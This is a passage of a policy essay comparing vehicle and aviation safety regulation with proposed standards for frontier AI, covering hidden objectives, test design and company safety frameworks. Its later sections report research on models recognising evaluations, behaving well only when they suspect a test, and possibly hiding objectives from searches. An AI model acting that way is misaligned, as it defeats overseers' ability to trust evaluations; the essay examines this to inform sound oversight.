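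The measurement problem was fairly easy to solve. NHTSA developed new specifications and in 1973 created a separate part of its regulations for them, according to a technical paper by Rhule. Yet airbags did not become compulsory until nearly 20 years after the original mandate. General Motors offered them from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. Chrysler and Ford fitted them widely at the end of the 1980s, in large part because customers were becoming more interested in safety.

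Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared airbags with catalytic converters and attributed their different outcomes to politics and to how each agency implemented its rule, rather than to differences in cost and complexity. NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, so companies had more to gain by fighting them. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the technology as a "black box" and overlooks how much development remained after the first airbags appeared. In their count of patents from 1968 to 1998, safety and emissions patents rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. Costlier safety requirements were also associated with more safety patents. The safety rules therefore seem to have encouraged invention, although inventions protect people only once companies install them in cars.

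Defeats in court helped change how NHTSA worked. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* describes how the agency turned from writing rules to recalling defective cars, and later returned to rules that mostly required technology the industry was already adopting. Companies had little reason to challenge such rules, and many of the improvements might have spread anyway. Mashaw and Harfst think deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to avoidable deaths, citing airbags as the example. The agency retreated to codifying existing practice because that was easier to defend in court, even when it did less for safety.

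### Truck brakes that failed in service

NHTSA's Standard 121, for trucks with air brakes, had a clear measure from the start. The 1970 proposal required a truck travelling at 60 miles per hour on a dry road to stop within 217 feet, staying in a 12-foot lane and not locking its wheels for more than a moment. Existing trucks generally needed far longer distances. NHTSA considered the target well within the state of the art because some trucks could already meet it and some cars and aircraft had antilock devices. But it raised the distance to 245 feet, then to 258, and postponed the starting date several times before applying the standard to trucks in March 1975.

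To make trucks stop that quickly, manufacturers had to fit much stronger front brakes. They also added antilock systems, in which a small computer on each axle briefly released the brake when a wheel began to lock. The standard did not explicitly require antilock systems, but in practice manufacturers could not comply without them. If the antilock failed, the stronger front brakes could lock the wheels, pull the truck to one side or make it jackknife.

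The antilock often failed. Radio interference could make it malfunction, and warning lights flashed without cause or failed to come on when there was a fault. Some drivers disconnected the lights, and the Greyhound bus company disconnected the antilock itself on its new vehicles. A spot check by Consolidated Freightways, a haulage company, found that 65 per cent of the devices on its new trailers malfunctioned. General Motors found 59 per cent out of action in its own check, and a later survey of trailers found 48 per cent. These checks covered few vehicles, but the failure rates were too high to dismiss.

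NHTSA had little evidence of its own to set against them. It relied on assurances from some manufacturers, the lack of reported accidents caused by antilock, and tests of just three tractor-trailers. In July 1976, more than a year after the standard took effect, its lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing since. The agency had lengthened the allowed stopping distance again, to 293 feet, so that manufacturers could use weaker front brakes, but it had refused to delay the starting date for trucks any further.

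In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit agreed that heavy trucks needed better brakes and that the aims of the standard were reasonable. But the agency also had a duty to ensure, as far as it reasonably could, that its rule did not make the roads more dangerous, so the court struck down the stopping-distance requirements from 60 miles per hour. This suspended the need for antilock brakes and heavier front axles until NHTSA had convincing evidence that the new systems were reliable and safe in use.

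NHTSA specified the grip of the test road by a "skid number", which was 75 for a dry surface. The court found this objective, because a truck would stop in the same distance whenever the conditions were exactly the same, but not practicable, because the grip of a real road changes with time and wear. A manufacturer could be sure of passing only by testing on a slipperier road than the rule specified and building stronger brakes than it required. NHTSA said that it allowed for this by testing on a grippier surface, but the court thought that manufacturers were entitled to a written rule rather than informal assurances. It also objected that small firms that turned bare truck chassis into dump trucks or cement mixers could not afford the road test, and that the agency had specified no other way for them to show due care.

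Antilock brakes eventually became reliable, and NHTSA required them again in March 1995. The rule applied to new truck tractors from March 1997, 22 years after the first attempt, and to new trailers and other air-braked trucks a year later.

### Why the three rules turned out differently

The exhaust rule had the best measurements. The EPA published a test along with the first limits, and the court dispute was about forecasting results nobody had yet obtained. The airbag rule had a poor instrument, which NHTSA replaced. The truck rule measured stopping distance well enough, but testing a new truck on a track could not show how its antilock system would behave after months on the road. Emissions regulators have since addressed a similar gap by testing cars already in use, without first checking whether the owners have maintained them properly, and they can order a recall if a model fails.

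The consequences of failure also differed. A car with a worn-out catalyst pollutes more but still runs, and the harm from one car is tiny. When truck brakes fail, people in the truck and in nearby cars may die, so a rule requiring stronger brakes could leave them worse off than no rule. Regulators could therefore accept a much higher failure rate under the exhaust rule. The risk of disaster there was mainly economic, and the D.C. Circuit worried about jobs and about penalising Ford for being ahead.

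All three deadlines moved, so flexibility alone can't explain the results. Ruckelshaus paired his delay with interim limits, which kept carmakers working and brought cleaner cars in the meantime. NHTSA's airbag postponements gave the industry a reason to keep resisting. The agency also repeatedly postponed its truck rule while the systems were in development, then stopped postponing it just as evidence of failures was accumulating. Both the Sixth Circuit and the Ninth Circuit thought the agency should reconsider the timetable, or even abandon a project, if companies showed that the device was not ready. A delay makes most sense when it depends on such evidence and a weaker protection stays in force.

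### Applying this to a model's hidden objectives

These rulings interpret American vehicle statutes and do not bind anyone writing AI standards, but they are a useful check on a rule requiring a company to show that its model has no hidden objectives. In 1972 the EPA could point to at least one car that had met the limits. No frontier model can serve as a similar example, because nobody can confirm that a particular model is free of hidden objectives. Such a rule would fall outside the National Research Council's definition of technology-forcing, which requires a successful pilot.

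It would also fail the Sixth Circuit's test, though perhaps not every part of it. A company could fix the version of the model, the questions and the settings, and have software score the answers. Repeating the evaluation would then give nearly the same score, and no one's opinion would affect it. But the score would not be decisive, because a model with a hidden objective might get the same score.

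A version of this problem has also arisen with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. If an AI model has a hidden objective, there may be nothing to measure outside the test until the model acts on it.

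A technology-forcing rule might work better if it set a target for finding objectives that testers have deliberately planted in test models. If today's best methods found 8 out of 20, for example, the regulator could require developers to find 16 within two years. An auditor could count the result, and the existing methods provide something like a pilot. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the regulator would have to design the test models and the scoring before the two years began. Judge Miller's approach would let the regulator require companies to help, which may be more realistic for AI because they control the models and employ many of the people who know how to study them. The regulator would then need to keep the final set of planted objectives secret, or companies could tune their methods to those examples.

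The truck brakes show what can go wrong if people rely on a safeguard that has only passed its official test. A company that trusted the search might give its model more freedom, much as trucks' stronger front brakes depended on antilock systems that often didn't work. If the company also trained the model against the search, the model might learn to hide its objective better. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, as it did with trucks.

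The deadline is the easiest condition to reproduce. A legislature could allow one suspension, require companies to submit their test results to get it, and keep interim safeguards, such as limits on what an unverified model may do without supervision. But deciding whether to grant the suspension would be harder than it was in 1973. The D.C. Circuit could compare the harm of wrongly granting a suspension with the harm of wrongly denying one because the National Academy of Sciences had estimated how much pollution a one-year delay would add. No one can yet make a comparable estimate of the harm from another year of models whose objectives nobody can verify.

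## Aircraft and self-driving software: requirements that testing cannot confirm

A truck's stopping distance takes a few seconds to measure, but aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody could confirm the rate by testing an aircraft before it enters service. They certify its software mainly by checking how developers wrote it. Self-driving cars present the same difficulty, and one of their safety standards, UL 4600, requires developers to argue, with evidence, that the car is safe.

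### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure either, however unlikely the fault is.

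British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Because adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which came to one per billion hours. The target therefore rests on the accident record of the time and a round-number guess at how many such failures were possible. The FAA has kept it because the resulting level of safety has been acceptable in service.

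The figure is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a failure at this rate would have about a 10 per cent chance of happening in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If an aircraft type had 100 such possible failures, each at the limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes.

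### Why testing cannot confirm it

Software fails when an input triggers a mistake that was there from the start, not because it wears out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) model this by assuming that every input has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a failure. The chance of processing *n* inputs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If inputs arrive steadily, this is very close to e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of failures per hour and *t* is the number of hours.

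Suppose a tester wants 99 per cent confidence that a program's failure rate is below one per billion hours. The test must be long enough that software failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1 per cent chance of running without a failure. If *r* is the failure rate and *t* is the test time, that chance is e^(−*rt*), which equals 0.01 when *rt* is about 4.6. With *r* at one per billion hours, *t* is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 525 years. Even for 50 per cent confidence, one copy would have to run for about 79,000 years without a failure.

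Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer with no prior opinion about the software. If it has run for *t* hours without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A thousand clean hours therefore justify even odds on the next thousand. Anyone who is confident of a million clean hours after such a test must have believed the software was that reliable before the test began.

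One way engineers have tried to shorten testing is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to show up. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out.

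Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. The same concern would apply to an AI company that relied on several similar models to check one another.

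### Certifying the steps instead

The aviation industry responded with DO-178, guidelines that RTCA, an American aviation standards body, first published in 1982. According to a passage from the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote, the drafters tried to set numerical limits on software errors but concluded that no existing method could estimate the probability of such errors reliably enough. The FAA also accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", meaning planned steps to find and correct errors.

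The 1992 edition, DO-178B, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure. The counts below come from Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), and the approximate rates come from the FAA.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
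| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

Most of the objectives are process requirements. Developers must write plans, review their work, and trace each requirement to the code and tests. People outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. An auditor can verify all of this from records. Holloway (2015) reports in *Explicate '78* that the next edition, DO-178C, came out in December 2011 after more than six years of committee work, and that regulators recognised it in 2013. DO-178C kept the same approach and raised the number of Level A objectives to 71.

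DO-178 also shows how codified practice can become hard to change. One Level A objective requires demanding tests of the code's branches. Rushby identifies three purposes it might serve: making testing thorough, forcing developers to write detailed requirements, and exposing code that nothing should ever reach. DO-178B doesn't specify which its drafters intended. A company that wants to substitute a newer method, such as mathematical proof, must show that the method meets the "intent" of the objective, and it could easily preserve one benefit and lose the other two. Writing down the reason for each requirement would make a standard easier to update, which matters even more for AI than for aircraft.

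### Does following the steps make software safe?

The table shows that Level A software must be a hundred times less likely to fail than Level B software, but DO-178B adds only one objective to achieve this. The guidelines don't explain why extra evidence that the code matches its requirements should produce a particular failure rate. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes a NASA and FAA project to reconstruct the missing argument. He provisionally sorted the 71 Level A objectives into 21 that bear on whether the software is correct, 36 that bear on how confident anyone can be that it is, and 14 that supply context.

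Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how much confidence a developer can draw from a method's past success. If the method has succeeded on all of *n* past projects, and an observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate depends on the earlier products having met the target and the new one being similar.

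The evidence for aviation's approach is its safety record. When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Half of all aviation deaths had once occurred when disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground, but computerised warning systems had largely ended such accidents.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The software met its specification, but the specification was unsafe. Rushby had reported years earlier that essentially all flight-software failures came from faulty requirements rather than programming errors. DO-178 is good at catching code that departs from its requirements, but it relies on separate safety work to get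 the requirements right.

Even before the MAX crashes, nobody could tell from aviation's safety record how much DO-178 had contributed to it. It may also have helped that aircraft makers are few and experienced, investigate accidents thoroughly, and change their designs slowly, with new generations 10 or 20 years apart. Rushby thought that DO-178B worked rather well but nobody knew exactly how well, or why. Several serious incidents had involved software that had flown far less than a billion hours, so he estimated the actual failure rate at perhaps one per ten million hours, or worse.

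Rushby also offers a way to connect careful development with a failure rate. Software can fail only if it contains a dangerous flaw, so the chance of failure is at most the chance that it has one multiplied by the chance that a flawed program fails. Careful development reduces the first number, and testing puts a limit on the second. If development leaves a one in ten thousand chance of a flaw, and testing shows that a flawed program would fail at most once in a thousand hours, the failure rate is at most one in ten million per hour, and neither number has to be impossibly small. But the chance of a flaw is still a judgement, and for a frontier AI model it would be hard to claim even a one in ten chance that no dangerous flaw exists.

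British nuclear regulators took a more modest approach. Draft guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini barred a plant's designers from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate safety system. An AI standard could similarly cap how much risk reduction a company may claim for any one safeguard, whatever its test results.

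### Safety cases and UL 4600

Self-driving cars pose the same testing problem as aircraft, though a less severe one. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car has a death rate no higher than one per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive it about 300 million miles without a death. A large fleet can drive that far, but only once the cars are on public roads, and the company will have changed the software many times along the way. The cars also differ too much, and change too fast, for a standard that lists proven steps, as DO-178 does.

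A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It must state its claims precisely. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended this approach for software in general, on the grounds that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A safety case reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whereas a DO-178 auditor compares a project with a fixed list.

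UL 4600, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer states which roads and weather the car will operate in and what level of risk it considers acceptable, then argues that the car meets that level under those conditions. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. It lists many hazards and topics for the argument to cover. Some are mandatory, and the developer may omit others if it explains why they do not apply.

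One branch of such an argument might claim that the car stops for pedestrians at night. The developer could support this with track tests, simulations, and a check that the data used to train the car's vision system included people in wheelchairs and people in dark clothing. The developer would also have to choose measurements that could later prove the claim wrong, such as how often cars on the road detect a pedestrian late. If the cars miss more people than the argument assumed, the developer has to revise the argument. The developer needs this feedback because no one can establish the failure rate in advance.

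An independent assessor checks that the safety case covers the required topics, that each claim follows from its evidence, and that the developer is collecting the promised measurements. The assessor does not give the car a standard driving test. A favourable assessment therefore means that the argument is complete and coherent, but it does not establish that the car is safe.

A company may decide that its product is safe and then write a safety case to match. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had prepared a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people working on it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Rushby reports that the inquiry judged the document worthless. He adds that a standard draws on the experience of a whole industry, whereas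 a safety case may draw only on that of the people who wrote and reviewed it.

UL 4600's lists partly guard against this, since an assessor can see when a topic is missing. They help less when a company presents weak evidence confidently, and they can only include hazards that someone has thought of. Holloway gives the example of a safety argument that addresses every identified hazard and so depends on the assumption that the developers found all the credible ones. A safety case at least makes that assumption explicit, so critics can challenge it. For a frontier model, the case would have to state explicitly that the model has no hidden objectives and list whatever evidence the company had for that claim.

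### What a clean test says about an AI model

Much of that evidence will be test results. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous. If its true failure rate were 0.03 per cent, the chance of this result would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below roughly 0.03 per cent. If people gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it could still fail 30,000 times a day without contradicting the test.

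Dividing three by the number of failure-free runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs, and one in a billion takes about three billion. AI is easier to test this way than aircraft, because a company can run many short tests at once. Butler and Finelli found that even very high reliability becomes measurable when a system handles few inputs in service and engineers can test it much faster than it normally runs. Testing that they estimated would take over a million years for a flight-control system would take 16 days for a program that received one input a month and needed a tenth of a second per test. But they warned that someone must check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

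That checking is a serious limitation for AI. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous actions, 10,000 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the rate is below about 0.06 per cent. The runs must also be varied, because repeating a hundred tasks a hundred times each gives little evidence about other tasks. Running three million test tasks would also be expensive if the model works on its own for a day at a time.

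All these figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini made this a condition of any prediction from test data, and noted that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. For ordinary software, the engineer has to choose a realistic mix of inputs. The program won't treat an input differently because it comes from a tester, unless someone has programmed it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. AI models can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

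### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

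The researchers calculated how often a model would give a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best, so the problem seems to be growing as models improve. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which tested nine models on 1,000 records. That study found results of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools.

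These scores are sensitive to the choice of records. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the least like tests. The model that had written a conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. The researchers partly corrected for this. Their result also measures only what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour.

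Other evidence suggests that they sometimes do both. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that in some sets of test runs Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated up to a third of the time. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, so a lack of remarks is poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

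Apollo Research and OpenAI went further in 2025 by intervening on a model's reasoning. When they removed the model's awareness of being tested, it reliably misbehaved more, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). This is the most worrying of these results because it means some good test scores depended on the model knowing it was being tested. A test can also overstate the danger, since a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

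Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten, always behaves well when it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit they support on the failure rate rises to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can support a limit.

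*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. A standard that required an outside evaluation would need to specify what happens when the evaluator declines to give a verdict. If it accepted any completed test, the company could look for a less scrupulous evaluator.

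More realistic tests would help, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers that evaluators look for arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such a job has good reason to suspect a test.

A standard could require developers to measure the problem and report it alongside their safety results. The institute's evaluators already record how often a model mentions being tested, and separately ask it to tell tests from real use. An auditor could repeat both measurements. But a low score would be reassuring only if the model answered honestly, which is doubtful for a model suspected of hiding something. Researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes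 simple classifiers that could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that the models use it.

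## Company safety frameworks and the state laws that rest on them

Aircraft software developers can work from a list of steps agreed on by an industry committee. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is the set of safety frameworks that companies have written for themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Because companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks, the laws' effect depends on what the companies promise and how easily they can change those promises.

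### What codified practice would contain

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which identifies nine elements that many of the frameworks share.

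| Element | What it covers | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | Preventing people from misusing a released model | 12 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Revision | Updating the framework | 12 |
| Security | Protecting model weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for stronger protection | 9 |
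| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Halting deployment | When to hold back a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When to stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing hard enough to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |

A typical framework describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and specifies when the company will test for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add safeguards and tighten security. If the company can't do so in time, it must withhold the model or stop developing it. The framework's governance rules specify who makes these decisions.

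A standard that codified only what all twelve frameworks share would cover deployment safeguards, accountability and revision. It would lack capability thresholds, so it would not specify when the safeguards had to become stronger. Including everything that at least nine companies promise would add the thresholds but still leave out full elicitation and the conditions for halting development. Omitting full elicitation is serious because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities can miss a dangerous one.

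The frameworks behind these counts also differ greatly in substance. Cohere's addresses risks such as malware and illegal discrimination, while most of the others focus on catastrophes. Google DeepMind's covers models that might resist human control, a risk that Meta's 2025 framework left out. Drafters who want to codify existing practice therefore still have to decide whose practice to codify.

### Promises about future models

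Much of a framework concerns models that do not exist yet. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for such commitments in 2024, saw them as a way to prepare for risks without slowing AI down before those risks appear. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help novices build weapons can still agree on what a company should do if one does. The company also doesn't have to pay for expensive safeguards until it needs them.

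An if-then commitment works only if people can tell when its condition has been met. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date is a good choice. Otherwise, each new model might look harmless merely because the previous year's models were nearly as helpful.

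A tester could give one group of novices the model and another group only the 2021 tools, then compare how many complete a set of laboratory tasks. Suppose 10 per cent succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it. The clause does not specify how large an increase must be to count as meaningful, so one assessor might call this one meaningful because the success rate doubled, while another might disagree because four out of five novices still fail.

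Adding a number would settle that dispute, but the trial would still be demanding. The tester would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The tasks would have to be harmless substitutes for making a weapon, so someone would also have to judge how well performance on them predicts the ability to make one. Companies seldom gather such evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of the nine AI companies it grades had run a trial with human participants for the flagship models it assessed.

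The "then" part of the if-then commitment is vague too. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That wording would fail the test the Sixth Circuit applied to crash dummies, which required compliance to be measured with instruments rather than judged by opinion. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the safeguards apply unless the company can show that the model falls below the threshold. An inconclusive test would then leave the safeguards in place, without a dispute over whether they apply.

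Numerical thresholds are not enough by themselves. xAI's framework has them for some risks, but the Future of Life Institute found that it does not specify which safeguards follow when a model crosses them. Frameworks can also become less precise over time. An early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of one threshold, but a version later that year referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates.

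A company can also commit to inventing a safeguard by a certain date, which resembles a self-imposed technology-forcing rule. Anthropic already had a "bug bounty" programme that paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method that found at least as much as all those outsiders together when testing its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had only "moderate confidence" of success, because this was still a research problem.

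Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties the company had run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a point of comparison, but Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and declared success itself. An outside auditor could have repeated the comparison, and a standard would probably require one to do so.

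### How the frameworks score against other industries

One research team has assessed the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. The team scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, then calculated a weighted average. It scored only the frameworks, not what the companies do in practice.

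Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That company scores 54 per cent in the newest version of the study, from 2026, and scored 52 and 51 in earlier versions.

The imaginary company can score much higher than any real one because it combines the strengths of several companies. Suppose one company scores 80 per cent for outside audits and 20 for internal oversight, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 50, but a company that copied the stronger half of both would score 80. In their frameworks, G42 promises annual external audits, OpenAI describes an internal safety advisory group, and Anthropic puts a named executive in charge of carrying out the framework. A standard could combine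 all three measures without requiring companies to invent new ones.

"Existing practice" could therefore mean about 18, 34 or 54 per cent on the same scale, depending on whether a committee codified the typical framework, the best one, or the best parts of all of them. The last option would be much more demanding, but it might not be realistic. A quarter of the top scores came from companies outside the leading five, which may find ambitious promises easier to make because, with their models, they are less likely to have to keep them.

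The room for improvement differs between the four areas.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Company frameworks contain the most good practice on governance and the least on risk analysis. Governance is probably ahead because banks, airlines and nuclear plants developed risk committees and internal audits long ago. On risk analysis, no company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99 per cent of jailbreak attempts. The researchers suggest that companies fall short on governance because they haven't adopted known methods, but may fall short on risk analysis because nobody has developed the methods yet. If so, a committee could codify governance rules now, but would have to write rules on measuring risk before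 an established practice exists.

The scoring criteria deserve some scepticism. To get full marks, a company must state how much risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. Aviation can do this because it has decades of accident records, but even in aviation nobody can confirm a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing. An AI company could raise its score by announcing that it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, although no one could check whether its models stayed below that figure. The researchers describe their criteria as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

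The study also measures whether a framework contains a promise, not how good the promise is, so a company that sets a capability threshold far too high can still earn points for having one. G42's third place also calls for some caution, because the organisation that published the first round of these ratings had helped write G42's framework. Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind here, but well below it in the Future of Life Institute's index, which also covers research, testing and conduct.

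### Four weakened promises to pause

A promise to stop development could be the most expensive one for a company to keep. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, published its latest index in July 2026, with grades from a panel of seven experts. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. The companies' documents largely support this finding, but the changes vary in size, and some of the old promises were weaker than they sounded.

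Anthropic made the clearest change. Its 2025 policy described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy allowed that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Version 3, released in February 2026, replaced the promise to pause unilaterally with a promise only to consider a pause, under conditions that depend on Anthropic's competitors. It also separates what Anthropic will do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

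OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, so this change was more than a year old when the index appeared. The framework still requires OpenAI to halt development at "Critical", its highest capability level, until suitable safeguards exist. But OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to another company's release if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

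Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, so it never promised a pause outright. A 2025 revision let the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The index's reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided its earlier pledge.

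In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. However, a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the listed threats, so the promise might never have applied to a model that was only as dangerous as a competitor's. Meta published a longer framework in April 2026 that also covers loss of control, but the reviewers judged that Meta had weakened its commitment to pausing.

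The main reason for these changes is competition. Anthropic explained its decision by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly wrote in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceeded with weaker safeguards.

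This is the prisoners' dilemma that makes companies reluctant to adopt externality standards. The argument is reasonable for any single company, but if every framework allows for what competitors do, one company that drops a safeguard gives all the others grounds to do the same. A standard that codified these clauses would make that weakness permanent, whereas a law that bound every company could remove the reason for them, at least within its jurisdiction.

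Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option of a joint pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, these offers apply only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The offers express a willingness to negotiate, but they don't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so nobody could check whether a company had kept to them.

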